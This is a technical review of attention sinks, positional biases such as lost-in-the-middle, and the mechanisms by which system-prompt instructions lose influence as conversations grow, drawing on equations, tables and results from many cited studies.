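Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token in every layer of Llama-2-7B beyond the first two. Deleting that token removes much of the softmax denominator. If it had 90% of a head's attention, every other token's weight becomes ten times as large. Line breaks at the start of the sequence worked almost as well as the original words, so the model needed something there, but it hardly mattered what.

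The effect was just as large in a chat model. Xiao and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B-Chat a continuous stream of easy science questions. The model answered 3.6% correctly when they kept only recent tokens and 71.3% when they also kept the first four tokens, the same as when it saw each question alone.

Suppose software ran the French conversation this way. At token 6,000, it would still have the first four tokens, but they might be only the markers that open the system message. "Answer only in French" would be gone, and the model could write fluent English. Xiao and colleagues say their method doesn't extend the context. In their long-running test, the answer to each question was just 20 lines back.

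### Why the first token?

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head whose query matches nothing in the context still has to put its attention somewhere, and spreading it over unrelated tokens would add their values to the hidden state. Xiao and colleagues argue that this attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it, which makes it the easiest one for training to turn into a sink. Attending to the first token changes the hidden state very little because its value vector is small.

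*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts an attention head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink in texts of 64 tokens, and 91% did when the tokens were random. Training the model for chat made almost no difference. In small models that the researchers trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

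Gu and colleagues then changed the design of attention to find the cause. In one version, each head had an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. About 73% of heads used this key as a sink, none used the first token, and prediction error stayed the same. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, heads went back to using the first token. This is strong evidence that a sink needs a distinctive key and a negligible value.

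Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately, nearly eliminated sinks. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Rescaling the sigmoid scores to sum to one brought the sinks back in the small models. The requirement that attention scores sum to a fixed total therefore explains much of the effect.

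An attention sink on the first token does not preserve the instructions. The first token can attend only to itself, so its key and value are identical whether the system prompt asks for French or German. If it is part of the instruction, it can carry its own content but nothing from the tokens after it. Gu and colleagues note that some models also form sinks on full stops or line breaks. A sink after the instruction could absorb some of its content, but if the sink's value is as small as the first token's, heads will pass on little of that content.

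### How a sink forms inside the network

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the circuit in a small, early language model. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b$, called a bias, to every query. The logit for the first token then has two parts:

$$s_{t1} = \frac{W_q h_t \cdot k_1}{\sqrt d} + \frac{b \cdot k_1}{\sqrt d}$$

The second part is the same for every position $t$, so it acts as a fixed bonus. It is large because the first position's key points in nearly the same direction as $b$. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and the first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into one with extreme values in three entries. The key matrices in later layers convert those entries into a key with this direction.

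The researchers tested this by disabling parts of the circuit while the model read 300 texts of 40 tokens each. The table shows the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
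| Erase the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
| Erase the three key-matrix columns for the extreme entries | 36.7% |
| Erase three random columns | 56.3% |

Erasing the first token itself had almost no effect on the attention sink, but changing its position vector nearly removed the sink. An instruction doesn't get this position-based boost in attention, so its attention logit varies with each new query.

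Not every model with attention sinks uses this circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models that lack query biases, feed-forward networks or position encodings. They explain how a sink forms in GPT-2, but not why training favours one.

Llama and Qwen models build their attention sinks from similar extreme values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, a feed-forward network in the second layer adds these values to a few entries of the sink token's hidden state, and another in the 31st layer cancels them. In between, the extreme entries account for most of the hidden state's magnitude, so when each layer normalises it, the other entries shrink to almost zero and the result is nearly constant. This gives attention heads a stable target, but it would also make it hard for a sink token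 to pass on any information it held about the prompt.

Extreme values aren't essential to a sink, though. Sun and colleagues suppressed the extreme values by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) also found that the two appear at different layers in Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others, but the extreme values appeared at layer 6 for both groups.

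Yang and Song looked for earlier signs in the hidden states. They compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before a sink had formed, and measured how the differences between tokens were spread over the main directions of the hidden states. This spread helped to predict how soon the sink would form, most clearly two to three layers ahead. ("Before" here means in earlier layers, not earlier in training.)

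They then altered only the spread, after the layer had computed its attention. This changed later sinks more than random edits of the same size did, so the hidden states have a causal role. The effects were small, and the edit weakened sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in gpt-oss. In Qwen2.5, reversing the edit's direction changed attention to the first token in the next layer by about two percentage points. Since the timing and strength of a sink depend partly on the text, two system prompts can get different amounts of attention for reasons unrelated to their instructions.

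### What a sink does for the model

One attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows why it is useful for a head to be able to do almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head makes a strong update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

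A proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this view for certain tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also serve the network as a whole by preventing over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and too much averaging makes their hidden states alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares a similar process in graph networks to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour is left. To describe the mixing, Barbero and colleagues bound how much a small change to token $j$ at the input can affect token $t$ after $L$ layers:

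$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial h_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } j \to t} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar a^{(l)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path is one route from $j$ to $t$ through the layers, by direct attention or by relay, and $\bar a^{(l)}$ is the attention along its step in layer $l$, summed over heads, plus a constant if the path stays at the same token. Attention that goes to the sink doesn't count toward any other path. A sink therefore lowers the limit on how far a change from "French" to "German" can spread, so it should weaken the instruction's effect on later tokens rather than protect it. But it also limits the spread of later messages.

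To test whether the sink reduces mixing between tokens, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the marker that normally serves as the sink. However, removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways, so the test can't fully isolate the sink's effect on mixing. In their own small models, prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they removed a marker that had always come first in training.

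Their other evidence avoids that problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were rare with 128-token contexts and much more common with longer ones, although all the models predicted text about equally well. Sinks are also stronger in larger models, which mix information between tokens over more layers. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token over 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

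### Do sinks take attention from the instructions?

In one sense they must, because any weight on the sink is unavailable to other tokens. But if the other logits stay the same, a sink takes the same proportion from all of them. Let $\tilde a_{tj}$ be the weight that token $j$ would get if the first token weren't in the softmax. Then

$$a_{tj} = (1 - a_{t1})\,\tilde a_{tj}$$

Suppose that without the sink a head would give 10% of its attention to the instruction and 90% to the chat. With 90% on the sink, the instruction gets 1% and the chat gets 9%. The head adds less to the hidden state, but the instruction's share of what it adds stays the same, apart from the sink's own small contribution. The sink therefore doesn't by itself increase the influence of later text relative to the instruction.

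Attention also depends on what heads learn during training. Sun and colleagues found that sinks bias some heads towards nearby text. A head that switches between a sink and the last few words carries little information from an instruction 6,000 tokens back, even if the sink is strong.

Removing sinks is a more direct test of whether they use up attention that the model needs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by giving each head a gate, a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

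$$o'_t = \sigma(W_g h_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When a head has nothing to add, its gate can shrink its output to near zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. With gating, average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues kept the multipliers above 0.5, so that no gate could close, average attention to the first token stayed at 45.1%. This supports the idea that sinks let heads add almost nothing to the output.

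They also tested models with and without gates on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. They first trained the models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 by adjusting the rotary encoding without further training.

| RULER score | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 after extension | 128,000 after extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 88.9 | 79.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| With gates | 90.6 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 58.8 |

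Before extension, removing the sinks barely changed the scores at 32,000 tokens, which suggests that sinks were not taking attention these tasks needed. After extension, the model with sinks scored much lower, but the gap is not clear evidence that sinks do harm, because it appears even at 32,000 tokens, a length both models had handled well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models which rely on sinks adapt poorly to the altered position encoding. The gates also improved the models in other ways, so the sinks may not account for the whole gap.

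The freed attention also doesn't necessarily affect the output. The gated model multiplied the output of its attention heads by 0.116 on average, so most of what the heads collected never entered the hidden state. An instruction in such a model could get twice as much attention and have no more influence.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* supports the same conclusion with a much smaller experiment, on models of about a million parameters with identical architecture. Models trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention, and those trained only to answer a final question gave it 4.9%, yet they recalled facts equally well (32.0% and 33.3%). But guessing among the candidate answers in the text would have scored 25%, so neither group had much recall to lose. Gates had no clear effect on sinks in these models, probably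 because brief training left them mostly open.

Most of the evidence suggests that sinks mainly absorb attention that no token needs, but Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sinks reduced the use of context and lowered accuracy. None of these experiments tested a standing instruction over a long conversation, which may be a harder case than recall. If a request doesn't match the instruction, the head may default to the sink, but the poor match is why the instruction lost the attention.

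### How a sink distorts measurements

If researchers count the first token as part of the system prompt, total attention to the prompt can stay high while attention to its instructions falls sharply. Suppose an attention head gives the first token a logit 11 higher than an ordinary chat token's, and initially gives each token of a 20-token instruction in the prompt a logit 6 higher. The table shows what happens as the conversation grows from 200 to 6,000 tokens, first with the instruction's advantage kept at 6 and then with it reduced to 3.

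| Case | First token | Instruction | Later text | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 later tokens, advantage 6 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 6,000 later tokens, advantage 6 | 81.0% | 10.9% | 8.1% | 91.9% |
| 6,000 later tokens, advantage 3 | 90.3% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

Between the first and last rows, the instruction loses 95% of its attention, but the prompt's total falls by only 9 points. Most of the attention the instruction loses goes to later text. The rest goes to the first token, which still counts toward the prompt's total.

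The distortion can also go in the opposite direction, because sinks lose attention as the text grows. In the million-parameter models trained to predict every token, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 12.6% as the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens. The total attention to a prompt could therefore fall mainly because its sink lost attention.

Li and colleagues measured their curve in one head of LLaMA2-7B, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in 92% of that model's heads. If the measured span included the first token, part of the curve may describe a sink and not the instructions. Lin and colleagues' figures for spoken style are less likely to have this problem, because they average only 0.6% by the fourth reply, and a strong sink inside the measured text would probably have raised that average.

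Some newer models have a sink outside the text altogether. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn one extra number $c$ for each head and add it to the softmax:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, so a head can ignore the whole context without putting weight on the first token. Attention to the prompt may then fall because the head has become idle, even if no other token has gained weight.

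## Does the lost-in-the-middle effect reach text at the very start?

The lost-in-the-middle effect is the tendency of models to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the start or end. A system prompt sits at the start, so the effect alone is no reason to expect the prompt to lose influence. But the start's advantage, called primacy bias, can shrink as the input grows, and in several models it disappears once the input fills more than about half of the context window.

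### Moving one document

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions from Google searches, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. The table shows the percentage of 2,655 questions that each of four models answered correctly when given 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
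|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% right without any passages, slightly better than it did with the answer in the middle of its input. The curve was much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT, and LongChat gained little from having the answer at the end. Human memory shows a similar U-shape, since people recall the first and last items of a list best.

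This comparison changes the answer's position while keeping the length fixed, but a system prompt stays at the start as the conversation grows. The next table uses Liu and colleagues' full results to show accuracy with the answer in the first or last passage as the number of passages increases.

| Model | First of 10 | First of 20 | First of 30 | Last of 10 | Last of 20 | Last of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
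| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| Claude-1.3 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 60.2 | 53.7 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 72.1 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 55.1 |

When the right passage was at the start, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 8.6 points in every model as the text tripled in length, while accuracy with it at the end held steady in two of them. So text at the start became a little less useful as more text followed it, even in the experiment that made the start's advantage famous. MPT, the only one of the two open models that uses ALiBi's distance penalty, lost the most at the start. The penalty can't be the whole reason, though, because MPT also lost 5.6 points at the end. The added passages were on related topics, so they also competed with the right one for attention.

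### When the start loses its advantage

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that later studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens had found the lost-in-the-middle effect, while one with about 100,000 tokens had not. They suspected that the effect depends on how much of its context window a model has filled.

They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input contained a short text, for example one stating that Julie is younger than Julian, at the start, middle or end of irrelevant material. The model then answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers added irrelevant material until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window, and measured two biases from the accuracy $A$ at each position:

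$$\text{primacy} = A_{\text{first}} - A_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \text{recency} = A_{\text{last}} - A_{\text{middle}}$$

Averaged over models and tasks, primacy stayed fairly stable until the input filled about half the window, then fell steeply. When the question only required finding a stated fact, primacy dropped below zero, meaning accuracy was lower for facts at the start than for those in the middle. Recency grew up to the halfway mark and then levelled off. The U-shape disappeared because accuracy fell at the start rather than rising in the middle. In the fullest contexts, accuracy was highest at the end, lower in the middle and lowest at the start.

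Veseli and colleagues found the same trend with factual questions about Wikipedia pages. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, also found that models were generally biased towards recent text in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Some Llama models were still biased towards the start, but in long inputs accuracy was often higher for facts in the middle.

Text at the start lost its advantage at a similar fraction of the context window in models with very different window sizes. Half a window is about 4,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B and 64,000 in Llama 3.1 70B. If the loss depended only on the number of later tokens, it should have happened at a similar length in both models. Training probably matters too. Developers adjust the rotary encoding and train on longer texts when they extend a window, and Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape may reflect training mostly on short sequences.

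This shift could account for some of the drift in earlier experiments. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 70B both have windows of about 8,000 tokens, so Robinette and colleagues' 10-round conversations filled about 11% of the window and their 50-round ones about 57%. But it can't explain the loss of the ADHD persona in Leins and colleagues' study. The persona faded fastest in the first few messages, when the conversation could have filled only a tiny part of a current model's window.

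The dip in the middle persists in newer models. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found a U-shaped accuracy curve in Qwen3 models of three sizes. Steering attention towards the middle passages raised accuracy there enough to invert the curve, which suggests that attention contributes to the dip. Steering attention towards all the passages could make the dip slightly worse.

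### Rules deep inside a long system prompt

A model might overlook a rule in the middle of a system prompt that is several thousand tokens long. However, tests of this effect give much less consistent results for instructions than for facts.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured compliance by a rule's place in a list. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on later ones. List length may distort these results, because late positions exist only in long lists, and nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15 rules. This would make late rules look harder to follow even if position had no effect. It would also make the advantage of later rules in Claude and Gemini look smaller than it is.

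*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five positions in the files that tell a coding agent how to work. It detected no U-shape or other pattern in adherence, although the data couldn't rule out a small U. The paper suggests that the lost-in-the-middle effect may depend on a question that points to one passage, and a standing rule comes with no such question. If so, experiments that hide facts in long texts may be a poor guide to system prompts, whether or not they find the effect.

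The way a model treats system text could also outweigh the effect of position. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of 160 rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in another Qwen model, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. The system prompt was otherwise empty, so the rules came near the start of the input in both versions, and the differences probably come from the role label rather than position.

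*Harness-IF* (2026) tested which instruction coding agents follow when two conflict. The user's instruction, the system prompt and the project files tied at an average rank of 2.2, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.8 and skill descriptions at 4.6. Because the user's instruction comes last in the context, the tie suggests that later text doesn't always take precedence. The test covered nine older models and only four pairs of conflicting instructions, and the full order held in just six of the models.

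### How early text gains influence with depth

One explanation for why a model would favour the start is that the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the text. A simple example has three tokens and two layers, and every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The example leaves out everything else in the network, including the hidden state each token carries over from the previous layer.

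In the first layer, token 1 can attend only to itself, so its new hidden state consists entirely of token 1. Token 2's is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3's is a third of each. In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each position, but those hidden states are already mixtures. Token 1's share of the result is

$$\frac13\cdot 1+\frac13\cdot\frac12+\frac13\cdot\frac13=\frac{11}{18}$$

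The table shows the make-up of token 3's hidden state as layers are stacked.

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Token 1 gets the same attention weight as the others in every layer, but it gains influence because later tokens have already absorbed some of its information and pass it on. Lee describes this as a longer runway, because early tokens have many chances to spread and refine their information, while the last token has to take in everything at once.

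*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves a general version for networks made only of attention layers with bounded weights. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every later token's hidden state approaches 100%. Attention doesn't have to be uniform for this to happen, because softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. A sliding window slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

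In the limit, though, this kind of primacy doesn't help a system prompt much. All of the influence goes to the first token, which is often just a marker, and the share of the instruction after it goes to zero. The paper also analyses a mask that lets the first $K$ tokens all attend to one another. Those $K$ tokens then share all of the influence, and none of their shares goes to zero. In this model, such a mask over the whole system prompt would keep its influence from vanishing, but ordinary chatbots use a causal mask throughout.

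Position encodings pull the other way. Suppose each layer applies ALiBi's penalty with slope $m$. After $t$ layers, the total influence of a token at distance $x$ is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance, and the second is the penalty. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With 32 layers, this is about 49 tokens at a slope of 1/2 and about 8,200 tokens at 1/256. A stronger penalty therefore moves the peak towards recent text, while more layers move it back towards the start.

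The researchers checked these predictions in small attention-only networks that were given eight labelled items and had to output the label of a matching item. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured earlier items more under every position encoding tested. ALiBi's penalty reduced this bias more than RoPE did. A U-shape appeared only when the training data placed the match at the start or the end and the network had a position encoding.

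### A U-shape before training

The three-token example leaves out residual connections. A real layer adds its output to the old hidden state instead of replacing it. Suppose each new hidden state is half old state and half attention output. After two layers, token 3's hidden state is 32% token 1, 24% token 2 and 44% token 3. The middle token now has the smallest share, so even three tokens and two layers can produce a U-shape.

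Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this idea to derive a U-shape that exists before any training. In an untrained network, queries and keys are random, so attention is nearly uniform, as in the example. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text and $H$ the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence on the last token is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

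With one layer this is flat, and with more it rises without limit towards the start. Adding up the density over the first fraction $x$ of the text gives that part's total share:

$$S_H(x)=x\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\frac{(\ln 1/x)^k}{k!}$$

The table applies the theory to a 500-token system prompt in a growing conversation. In the last row, attention supplies only 10% of each layer's new hidden state, a value chosen for illustration, and the residual connection supplies the rest.

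| Layers | Prompt's share in 10,000 tokens | Prompt's share in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 65% | 23% |
| 8 | 99% | 83% |
| 24, with residual connections | 31% | 10% |

The prompt's share falls in every row because a prompt of fixed length makes up a smaller fraction of a longer text, but it falls much more slowly with several layers than with one. In the last row, making the text ten times longer cuts the share to a third. So many layers reduce dilution but don't remove it, at least if attention is uniform. The last row resembles the rows for two and four layers because attention moves information only 2.4 times on average over 24 layers, and otherwise the information stays at the same position.

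Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B by measuring how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the final hidden state. The resulting curve was U-shaped, and its ranking of positions matched the predicted ranking with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector.

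Ordinary pretraining didn't flatten the U-shape in the same model. The peak was about 100 times as high as the lowest point before training and about 1,000 times as high afterwards. These ratios are much less extreme than the factorial "dead zone" that the paper describes. For 24 layers, $1/(H-1)!$ is about $4\times10^{-23}$, but that formula leaves out residual connections, which carry much more information out of the middle.

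Before training, the right-hand side of the U is also very narrow, with a spike only at the final token, whose hidden state passes straight up through the residual connections. In Liu and colleagues' task, the last passage comes before the question, so this spike can't explain that passage's advantage. The broader preference for recent text appeared only with training, when the peak spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens.

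### Measuring how much each layer mixes

How much influence the start keeps depends heavily on the balance between attention and the residual connection. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured it in each layer of trained models instead of assuming one value. They describe how layer $l$ moves information between positions as

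$$R^{(l)} = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A^{(l)}$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights averaged over heads, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda_l$ is attention's share of the update. For models with RoPE, they adjusted the weights to account for the value vectors. Multiplying the layers' matrices gives each input token's influence on the last position. They proved that, under mild conditions, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start with each layer, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end.

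They also proved that the first token's share of influence approaches 100% if the values of $\lambda_l$ add up to infinity over infinitely many layers, as they do when every layer has the same positive value. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Real models have too few layers to reach either limit.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared the theory with ten trained models. They measured each token's influence by how much a small change to its embedding altered the probability of the predicted next token. The distance between the predicted and measured curves is how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this distance was 0.62 when the theory included only attention, and 0.09 when it used the measured balance between attention and residual connections.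 Assuming an equal balance in every layer gave 0.60, hardly better than ignoring residual connections.

The attention-only version puts nearly all influence on the first token, so its distance of 0.62 implies that the average position of the measured influence was about 60% of the way through the text. In these measurements, both ends of the text influence trained models more than the middle does, and overall the influence is weighted slightly towards recent text.

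The researchers also strengthened or weakened attention's contribution inside six of the models. Primacy and recency changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that the balance has a causal role. The main weakness for long conversations is that the tests were short, with only 256 tokens in the main tests and 2,048 in the longest. The researchers also leave open whether these influence curves explain the dip in accuracy.

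### What the training data demands

In another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue instead that models develop the curve as they adapt to tasks that need different parts of the input. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

In a task called free recall, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. They learned to do this almost perfectly but tended to begin with the first items, even though the training answers were in random order. In a second task, running span, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and they recalled those closest to the end best. When the two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy at recalling the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began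 from either end of the list.

The preference for the end is expected, since the combined training required the last few items twice. The preference for the start is more surprising because no task favoured it. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing text in order. A recurrent network, which processes one item at a time, also favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder can attend to the whole list in both directions, didn't.

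They also disabled attention layers in which a head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention. This removed the preference for the start and reduced recall across the whole list in the GPT-2 models, but had no significant effect on running span. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses. These results are harder to reconcile with the view that sinks merely absorb unneeded attention, although disabling whole layers may also have damaged other functions.

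The same U-shape appeared when the models filled in missing parts of a sequence of symbols, a task closer to ordinary language-model training. The effect was again much weaker in the Llama model. However, a list of 64 items is very different from a conversation, and none of these models was trained on natural text.

### Where the accounts conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a U-shape needs suitable training data. Chowdhury finds one in untrained networks, while *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* found one only after training on data that favoured both ends. Both results can be true, because the small networks in the second study had no residual connections. The studies also measured different things. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the last hidden state is to each position, and the other study measured whether the network retrieved the right answer.

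Liu and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity doesn't determine accuracy. Llama-2-7B has a causal mask, residual connections and 32 layers, so it would favour the start if these features were enough. Instead it favoured only the end, with or without chat training, while the 13B and 70B versions had U-shaped accuracy curves. The larger models are deeper, which fits the idea that primacy grows with depth, but the Qwen2 model had strong primacy in its influence curve with only 24 layers.

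A causal mask over the documents isn't necessary for the dip in accuracy either. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder can read the passages in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position when the input was within the 2,048 tokens it was trained on, but a U-shape appeared with longer inputs. Theories based on the causal mask don't explain this, but the unfamiliar length might, as it might in Veseli and colleagues' experiments.

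Chowdhury also argues that changing position encodings treats only a symptom, because the U-shape exists without them. That doesn't follow for trained models, whose queries and keys are no longer random. Zhang and colleagues greatly improved retrieval in two trained models by changing only the positions given to RoPE, while the softmax still covered the same text.

The best evidence that training can change the curve comes from *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), which describes further training of Mistral-7B on long texts where the answer to a question could depend on any short segment. This largely overcame the loss of information in the middle without changing the architecture. So the causal mask and residual connections may set a starting point, but they don't by themselves determine how well a trained model uses each position.

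The training-demand account could also explain why an instruction at the start fades. If most of the conversations in a model's chat training are short, the model gets little practice following an instruction from tens of thousands of tokens back. It would then learn to use the start of a short context better than the start of a long one, as Veseli and colleagues observed for facts. Researchers could test this directly by training identical models on conversations of different lengths, each with a single early instruction that applies throughout, and comparing how far into a conversation the models keep following it.

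## Why do recent messages and the model's own replies outweigh the prompt?

Recent text outweighs the system prompt partly because it is closer to the next reply. It is also usually about the same subject as that reply, and it includes the model's own latest replies, which serve as examples of what a reply should look like. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because a model's early wrong answer can persist even after the user corrects it.

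### Why training favours nearby text

A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text, and every token counts about equally towards the average error. Most tokens depend mainly on the words just before them. For example, once a 200-token reply has begun "Je vous conseille de", those words alone make French the likely language of the next one. The instruction to answer in French matters most for the first word or two, so only about 1% of the reply's tokens strongly train the model to use it. An attention head that uses the last few words lowers the error on nearly all the reply's tokens.

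Because attention concentrates on nearby text, a model such as Llama-2-13B can predict text well without most of its context, and engineers use this to make models faster. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume this concentration in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*. One of their three shortcuts has deeper layers attend to progressively fewer older tokens, and the three together kept accuracy close to that of full attention. But this doesn't show that models favour nearby text because of its position, since in ordinary writing nearby words also tend to be the most relevant.

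### One English reply under a French-only prompt

Some attention heads, called "induction heads", copy patterns. Elhage and colleagues described them in small transformers. The circuit needs two layers. A head in the first layer adds information to each token's hidden state about which token came before it. A head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and makes those tokens more likely to come next. If "Marie" was followed by "Curie", the head makes "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears.

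In a chat, the same marker opens every assistant turn, so as the sixth reply begins, an induction head can match the first words of the five earlier replies. If the system prompt asks for French and all five replies are in French, copying supports the prompt. If the model slipped into English in the fifth reply, the most recent match favours an English word. Literal copying explains only repeated words, so to continue a language or a tone, heads would have to match more abstract features of the earlier replies.

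A toy calculation shows how one slip can lead to more. Let $s$ be how strongly the prompt favours French, $u$ how strongly the user's English messages favour English, and $c$ the influence of the model's previous reply:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{English})} = s - u \pm c$$

The last sign is plus if the previous reply was in French and minus if it was in English. The table uses invented values, $u = 1$ and $c = 1.5$.

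| Prompt's influence $s$ | Chance of English after a French reply | Chance of English after an English reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 73% |

With the stronger prompt, one English reply makes another about 13 times as likely, but a run of English lasts only 1.6 replies on average, compared with 3.7 under the weaker prompt. Copying also helps the model keep following the instruction once it is doing so. Without the copying term, the stronger prompt would leave a 12% chance of English in every reply, instead of 3% after a reply that followed the instruction.

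Robinette and colleagues' experiment with rewritten replies fits both parts of this explanation. Llama 3 70B mostly followed its instruction when the earlier replies had followed it, and mostly broke it when they hadn't. A model can even learn a rule it was never given from examples. In self-chat experiments, assistants adopted their partner's instruction from its messages alone.

### Replacing the model's own replies

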